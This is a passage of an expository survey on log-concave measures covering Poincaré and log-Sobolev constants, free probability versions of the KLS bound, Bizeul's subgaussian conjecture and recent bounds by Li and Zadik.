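The Poincaré-type inequality for moment measures gives Var(|Y|²) ≤ 4E⟨HY,Y⟩. The first two terms therefore add up to at most a quarter of Var(|Y|²), which is at most 2n. The last term is also at most 2n. Altogether Var(Q) ≤ 16n + 4n = 20n, which gives the constant 20.

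Like the note on slicing, this proof depends on quadratic functions and does not need the full KLS conjecture. Jiang, Lee and Vempala had connected bounds in the two problems when both bounds are powers of n, but Liu notes that their result does not show that the two constant bounds are equivalent.

### A version for non-commuting variables

Diez's free version of the KLS bound replaces the random vector with a tuple of n operators that need not commute. Such tuples arise as limits of large random matrices. The tuple's "conjugate variables" replace ∇V, and the condition that their derivative is nonnegative replaces the convexity of V. Diez proves that the resulting bound does not depend on n and deduces a free version of the thin-shell estimate.

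Klartag's proof of the improved Lichnerowicz inequality starts from an eigenfunction for the smallest positive eigenvalue. Such an eigenfunction exists for ordinary measures with positive curvature, but nobody knew in general whether one existed in the free setting. Participants in a 2006 workshop had raised a closely related question. Diez shows that positive curvature makes the spectrum discrete in the free setting too, with finitely many independent eigenvectors for each eigenvalue. In the simplest case, the free counterpart of the Gaussian, the eigenvalues are the whole numbers k = 0, 1, 2, …, and k has multiplicity n^k. The existence of an eigenvector then leads to a free version of Klartag's inequality.

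### The logarithmic Sobolev inequality

The logarithmic Sobolev constant C_LS of a measure is the smallest number for which

E[f² log f²] − E[f²] · log E[f²] ≤ 2C_LS · E|∇f|²

for every smooth function f. It is at least as large as C_P, and a finite value has stronger consequences. For the Langevin diffusion, the relative entropy falls at least as fast as e^(−2t/C_LS). Relative entropy is at most the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so a start with divergence e^1000 has relative entropy of at most about 1,000. If C_LS were 25, reducing this to 0.01 would take at most 144 units of time, compared with the 12,560 that the Poincaré inequality allows for the chi-squared divergence.

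The inequality forces every Lipschitz function to have Gaussian-type tails, so C_LS is infinite for the exponential distribution. Bizeul conjectured that, among log-concave measures, heavy tails of linear functions are the only obstacle. Call X K-subgaussian if

E e^(⟨u, X − EX⟩) ≤ e^(K²|u|²/2) for every vector u.

The conjecture is that C_LS ≤ CK² in every dimension. Bobkov's earlier work gives the bound CK²n, and Bizeul improved this to CK²√n. The factor √n appears as n^(1/4) in Bizeul's paper because the paper bounds the square root of C_LS.

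Bizeul also explained why the results on stochastic localization did not carry over. They hold for every log-concave starting measure, including the exponential, for which the inequality fails. A proof therefore has to use the subgaussian tails, but a change of measure can remove them. One example is the density on the interval [−√3, √3] proportional to e^(αx), with α large. Nearly all the mass lies within a distance of order 1/α from the right end, so K is of order 1/α. Stretching the interval by a factor of α makes K of constant order. An exponential tilt can then cancel the exponential factor, leaving a uniform measure with variance α². The KLS proofs avoid this difficulty because every tilt preserves log-concavity. Bizeul did prove C_LS ≤ 4β² for log-concave measures whose variance stays below β² in every direction under all exponential tilts combined with factors e^(−t|x|²/2).

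In November 2026 Li and Zadik lowered the bound to CK²n^(1/4). They used Milman's theorem that Gaussian concentration implies a log-Sobolev inequality for log-concave measures. When K = 1, this means that C_LS is at most of order B if the mass farther than r from any set of measure one half is at most about e^(−r²/B) for every r.

For r up to about n^(1/4), an earlier estimate by Bizeul gives e^(−cr). For larger r, Li and Zadik compare μ with an average ν_t of the measures that stochastic localization produces, drawing the noisy observation from a standard Gaussian instead of its true distribution. They show that ν_t has log-Sobolev constant at most 2/t and that log(1 + χ²) is at most of order nt³, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of μ from ν_t. Choosing t of order r/√n for each r up to √n gives a bound of e^(−cr³/√n). In dimension 10,000, ignoring constants, the exponents are r up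 to r = 10 and r³/100 beyond it. Each is at least r²/10 in its range, so B = 10 = n^(1/4) is enough. The proof needs a bound on C_P, but Chen's 2020 bound is enough, so the KLS theorem would not improve the result.

By then OpenAI had announced a proof of Bizeul's full conjecture, which states that C_LS ≤ CK² for every centred K-subgaussian log-concave measure. The proof was part of a release of 722 papers on 6 October 2026. Li and Zadik, who worked independently, note that it also appears to use conditional distributions given a Gaussian observation. These are the localized measures μ_t, so OpenAI's approach returns to them despite the obstacle Bizeul described.

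### The best constant

The largest possible C_P for an isotropic log-concave measure lies between 4, the value for the exponential distribution, and 25. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan say that refinements may lower the upper bound, but their method cannot reach 4 without a new first step, because the current first step already gives 5 for the exponential distribution.

The value 4 is a natural guess because the product of exponential distributions is also the worst case for the thin-shell inequality. The corresponding sharp result for quadratic forms does not settle whether 4 is correct, since the functions used to show that C_P = 4 for the exponential distribution are close to exponential functions, not quadratic ones.

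ψ_n is known to lie between √3 ≈ 1.73 and 8.9. The lower bound comes from cutting the isotropic cube in half parallel to a face. The cut has boundary measure 1/√12 and each half has mass 1/2, so the ratio of boundary measure to mass is 1/√3. In dimension one, the interval has ψ_μ = √3 and C_P ≈ 1.22, while the exponential has ψ_μ = 1 and C_P = 4. The worst measure for cuts may therefore differ from the worst for the Poincaré inequality, and a sharp bound on one constant need not give a sharp bound on the other. Even in dimension one, combining the sharp bound ψ_μ ≤ √3 with Cheeger's inequality gives only C_P ≤ 12.
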